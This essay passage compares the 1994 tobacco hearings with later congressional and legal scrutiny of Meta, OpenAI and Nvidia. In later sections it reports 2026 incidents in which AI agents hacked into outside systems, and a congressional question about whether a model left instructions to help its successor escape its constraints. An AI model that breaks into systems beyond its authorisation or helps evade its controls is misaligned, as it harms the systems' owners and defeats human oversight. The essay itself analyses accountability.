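Another, simpler reply is that Blumenthal was mostly talking about concealment, and a company can mislead Congress about a modest harm as well as a huge one. I think this works as a defense of the "playbook" charge, but it does not justify Markey's cigarette comparison.

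### The chief executives testify

Zuckerberg and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok appeared voluntarily before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 31 January 2024, at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. The committee had to subpoena the other three chief executives: Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord. X and Discord would not accept the subpoenas on their chiefs' behalf, so the committee asked the US Marshals to serve them.

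Zuckerberg testified that the existing science had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. This position was more careful and far more defensible than the one the tobacco chiefs had taken. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, then pressed him to apologize to the families in the room, many of whom held photographs of their dead children. Zuckerberg stood, turned around and told them, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through," but did not say that his company had caused it.

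By then Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in late 2021, often announced safety measures just before it had to face legislators. It paused its plan for a children's Instagram three days before Davis testified. In December 2021, it launched a "Take a Break" reminder the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee. It tightened teenagers' message settings the week before the 2024 hearing, and that September it introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings, the day before a House committee took up a children's safety bill. Some of these features were surely already in development, but the hearings probably affected when Meta released them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that child safety experts and some former employees have long dismissed such features as little more than attempts to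 look good.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. Civil liberties groups objected that companies would remove lawful material to protect themselves. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal asked the five executives in turn whether they supported the bill, and only Spiegel and Yaccarino gave a clear yes. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

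In June 2026 the House passed its own package, 267 to 117, without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a version that kept the duty, but it still needed a full Senate vote and an agreement with the House (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers disagree about whether companies should be liable for harm, and the tobacco bills of the 1990s failed over the same question.

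### The trials of 2026

Federal law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs sued over design, arguing that the companies had built features that hook children. In 1994, Mississippi's attorney general had found a similar way around the tobacco industry's usual defense.

More than 3,000 cases went into a joint proceeding in California's state courts, and a similar number into a federal one. The first test case in the state proceeding concerned a young woman known as K.G.M. Tech Newsday's *TikTok settles landmark social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported that Snap and TikTok settled with her in January. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable, with damages of $6 million. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta in another case the day before. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that the Los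 Angeles judge refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict. Meta appealed in July.

The states' case was far larger. Four of the 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023 went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, reported that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more if its rivals accept comparable terms. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls the settlement the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases.

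The product changes may matter more than the money. Spread over ten years, the full $17.1 billion comes to less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Under the terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop showing them counts of likes. If rivals adopt similar rules, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Two days after the deal, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would adopt such rules, according to Swift (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*.

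The companies have kept settling since. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. Bansal (2026) reported in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that by 2 November all four companies had settled confidentially with the two teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses, especially on causation, but do not trust juries to accept them. If Dickinson is right, the settlements are little evidence of whether the science favors the plaintiffs.

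### Testimony or documents?

The state settlement can be traced most clearly to documents. Ortutay and Chan trace the attorneys general's investigation to newspaper reports, beginning with the *Journal*'s in 2021. Those reports came out before either hearing, so the states would probably have investigated without the hearings. The lawsuits then gave plaintiffs access to company files that Haugen had never copied. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and longtime critic of Snap, told Bansal that the company settled in November to keep thousands of documents from becoming public. Gardner is guessing at Snap's motive, but her guess is plausible.

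The testimony was of some use in later lawsuits and legislation. The states' 2023 complaint quoted statements executives had made to Congress and called them misleading, just as the attorneys general had cited the 1994 denials. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified to another of Blumenthal's subcommittees in 2023 and then at the Oakland trial. The hearings also gave the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act their best material, and the Senate voted on the bill six months after Zuckerberg apologized at the 2024 hearing. But the Commerce Committee had already approved the bill twice before that hearing, so the hearing can only have added momentum.

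The public may get fewer documents from Meta than it got from the cigarette makers, which had to put their internal papers online under the 1998 settlement. Meta's settlement gives an independent auditor access to its data and internal communications, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

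## How well does the comparison fit the hearings on AI?

The comparison fits badly on the point that made the 1994 hearing famous. The tobacco executives denied a harm that scientists had already established, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators under oath that his industry could do great damage. The comparison fits better for questions about a chatbot's effect on a teenager, or about what a company did after one of its models broke into someone else's computers. The companies hold records that outsiders have not seen, and Congress has had trouble getting their executives to answer questions about these subjects.

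### What Altman asked for in 2023 and in 2025

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, held a hearing on rules for AI. The three witnesses were Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. All three took an oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom.

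Nobody at the session mentioned tobacco, cigarettes or nicotine, according to the rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*. Cory Booker mentioned Twinkies, which had also come up in 1994, but only to complain that they cost less than an apple. Blumenthal, who had announced Facebook's "big tobacco moment" 19 months earlier, compared AI with social media and mostly blamed Congress for having acted too late. Other senators compared AI with the printing press, the atom bomb, nuclear power plants and the car.

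Altman made his main admission only after prompting. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

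John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted specific proposals. Altman suggested an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted outside audits and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told another senator that existing models didn't need licensing, but more powerful future systems would. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Lindsey Graham questioned her more harshly for this than anyone questioned Altman.

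Most of the senators treated Altman as an ally. Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. Blumenthal said that many industries claim to favor rules, "but not those rules", but he sensed that the AI industry's willingness was genuine. Josh Hawley was less friendly. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?", and Altman asked whether people couldn't already do that.

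Two years later Altman gave different advice. On 8 May 2025 he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted as little regulation as possible. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it," but added that it could be helpful. He still supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

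This is hard to reconcile with the tests he had proposed in 2023. Altman could fairly reply that his earlier plan covered only the most capable models. The politics in Washington had also changed, and a witness who wanted Cruz's help had good reason to talk about beating China. An oath does not commit a witness to his old policy recommendations. The reversal is a reason to doubt how firmly Altman held his 2023 position, but it is not evidence that he lied about it.

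### Chatbots, children and the 2026 lawsuits

People have applied the tobacco comparison to AI mainly when discussing harm to children. In September 2025 Megan Garcia testified to a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia said that chatbot companies had deliberately designed their products to hook children. Ed Markey had made the same accusation about Instagram when he called it a "first childhood cigarette".

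By June 2026 the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" had been applied to AI, in the headline of Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The article opens with Markey saying that Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment had come, but he was talking about social media. Stan argues that the same kind of lawsuit now threatens chatbot makers. Character.AI had settled, more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI, and courts had refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman had told Graham in 2023 that OpenAI wasn't claiming that protection.

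Florida's case is probably the largest of these. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for playing a part in mass shootings, Stan reported. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold Altman personally liable.

These suits closely resemble the tobacco cases in form. A state sues over a consumer product, alleges that the maker knew it was dangerous, and gets a chance to demand the company's files. But the evidence of harm is much thinner. By 1994 researchers had studied smokers for decades, while the chatbot plaintiffs have a small number of terrible cases and must show that the product caused the harm in each one. A suicide usually has several causes, and in a mass shooting the shooter's own actions are also a cause. Florida's allegations may turn out to be right, but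 they have not yet been proven.

### The attempts to get executives under oath

In the summer of 2026, attention shifted to a different harm. AI companies disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves.

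On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and several colleagues sent three letters. In the first, they asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for public hearings and wrote that "the CEOs of the largest AI companies should answer questions under oath" about what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They sent the other two to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that most coverage ignored these two letters, although they contained the sharper questions.

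Casar's group could only ask, because Democrats were in the minority and Johnson and the Republican committee chairs made the decision. Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. On that visit, Altman told Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring government approval of models. Henry Waxman didn't face this obstacle in 1994, because his party ran the House.

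Johnson met AI executives again on 29 September, when he and President Trump hosted them behind closed doors at the White House. The executives signed a commitment to safety values, including layers of controls and audits, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

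Hawley, a Republican who chaired a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, held a hearing on the hacking incidents the next day. As chair, he could at least choose his witnesses. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Private meetings can be useful to both sides, but they leave no sworn record.

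The five people who did take the oath were all outsiders. Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn run METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the technology's progress. Kurt Gaudette came from the cybersecurity company Dragos, and Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown. They could explain how such incidents happen and what to do about them, and Hobbhahn recommended requiring that evaluators work inside the companies while models are in development. None of them could say on OpenAI's behalf what its managers had known.

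Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He had suggested roughly the same thing to Altman in 2023. Ohm said that state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. Criminal law would be harder to use, because hacking statutes can require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them with human culprits in mind. Prosecutors in the tobacco case had struggled to prove what seven men believed, and with an AI agent, it's possible that nobody intended the break-in.

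The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand answers without a majority in Congress. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency also took action against the Joe Camel advertising campaign in 1997. The FTC normally takes testimony in private, however, so the public may not learn what the executives said unless the agency goes to court.

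Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which removed the obstacle Casar had run into. They can issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. The Democrat in line to chair the House Oversight Committee advised the people he plans to investigate to "lawyer up," according to ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026).

Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. She had asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, whether criminals could misuse commercial chatbots. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). The companies mostly replied that they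 were still improving their safeguards.

Hassan will therefore start with a government test of the product, which Waxman also had. FDA chemists had measured the nicotine in cigarettes before the executives testified in 1994. Such a test can show what a chatbot does for a stranger who asks, but not whether the company already knew it would do that.

It is less certain that the new majority will make AI safety its priority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running collection of lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate, and the entries from late November are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia.

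### Denying a harm and announcing one

The 1994 hearing was damaging because the executives' testimony contradicted their companies' files. That seems unlikely to happen to Altman, who has already told the Senate that his industry might cause significant harm to the world. A leaked memo in which an OpenAI researcher worried about catastrophe would mostly confirm what he has said in public. Lawmakers also have no equivalent of the Surgeon General's 1988 report to cite against him, because the worst outcomes he describes have not happened and experts disagree about how likely they are.

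The usual reply is that a company can warn about a danger and still fight any law that would require it to act. Altman's record gives this some support. In 2023 he asked for a licensing agency, in 2025 he called mandatory vetting disastrous, and in 2026 he argued against requiring approval for models. His 2023 warnings were also mostly about future systems, and a company risks little by being frank about rules that would not affect it until later.

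But the record is mixed. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee. After declining Hawley's invitation, OpenAI said that it wanted a federal law that "materially raises the safety bar". An executive can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that a particular bill is bad. Anyone who wants to show hypocrisy would have to compare, bill by bill, what a company told senators in public with what its lobbyists asked for in private.

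The closest tobacco parallel here is probably the hearing of January 1998, when most of the chiefs conceded that nicotine was addictive because they wanted Congress to pass a settlement. Marcus warned in 2023 of a related danger, that big companies would welcome rules too expensive for small ones to follow. Philip Morris's rivals made the same complaint when the company backed the 2009 tobacco act. Altman had at least anticipated this, telling the senators to put the pressure on OpenAI and Google and spare start-ups. Unlike the tobacco companies in 1998, he did not ask for protection from lawsuits.

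### Questions that records could answer

Admitting that AI might be catastrophic commits a company to very little. Altman made several narrower claims under oath in 2023, and those are easier to check.

Some of Altman's statements were about testing. He said that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its best model at the time, before releasing it, and that it brings in outside experts before any new release. For every model since then, a committee could ask who tested it, when they finished, what they found and when the company released it. Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Because a company chooses the names of its models, it would be safer to ask whether OpenAI was training, or planned to train, any model using more computing power than it used to train GPT-4.

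The incidents of 2026 can be examined in the same way. One question in the August letters was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The company should be able to answer that from its logs. The logs should also show when staff discovered each break-in, and the company's correspondence should show when it told the system's owner.

On children, Altman told Jon Ossoff that OpenAI tries not to design its products to maximize engagement, and conceded that children get around its age limits "all the time". This answer is much franker than James Johnston's "We do not market to children", but internal documents could still contradict the claim about engagement. If managers set targets for how long teenagers spend talking to ChatGPT, for instance, there will be a record of it. The tobacco comparison fits best here because the dispute is about what a company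 knew and did, which can be settled without predicting the future.

Testimony by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, showed how much depends on the wording. He testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 about the smuggling of restricted AI chips to China, not about chatbots or rogue agents. But in his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he framed a denial as a belief, as the tobacco executives had. He said, "It is my belief that NVIDIA has not sold restricted chips" to customers that the company "believed" were diverting them to China.

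That sentence describes two beliefs, Huang's own and his company's at the time of each sale. Proof that smugglers had obtained Nvidia's chips would not contradict it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the committee's chairman the same day that he believed smuggling was going on. To show that he had sworn falsely, a prosecutor would need evidence of what he privately thought. The same difficulty protected most of the seven executives in 1994.

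Suppose a senator asks Huang, "Did you believe that Megaspeed was diverting your chips?" Press reports have connected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, with possible diversion. Huang has already stated that he did not believe it was diverting chips, and later revelations about Megaspeed can't make that statement untrue.

The senator could instead ask, "On what date did an Nvidia employee first raise a concern about Megaspeed in writing, and did Nvidia supply any chips to it after that date?" The answer would be a date or "never", which emails and shipping records could confirm or refute. Huang might not know, so the committee should send him the question in advance and ask for the records with his reply. A wrong date could still be an innocent mistake, and a perjury charge would still require proof that he knew it was wrong. But senators would learn from the records what happened, whatever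 Huang believed.

A committee can also put the same factual question to two people separately. House members questioned Huang in private for 11 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the following day. In its summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the two accounts appeared to contradict each other on several issues, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). The committee hadn't released either transcript by the time of the Senate hearing, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the contradictions were. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Two colleagues can remember a meeting differently without either lying, and checking the minutes is usually the quickest way to find out who is right.
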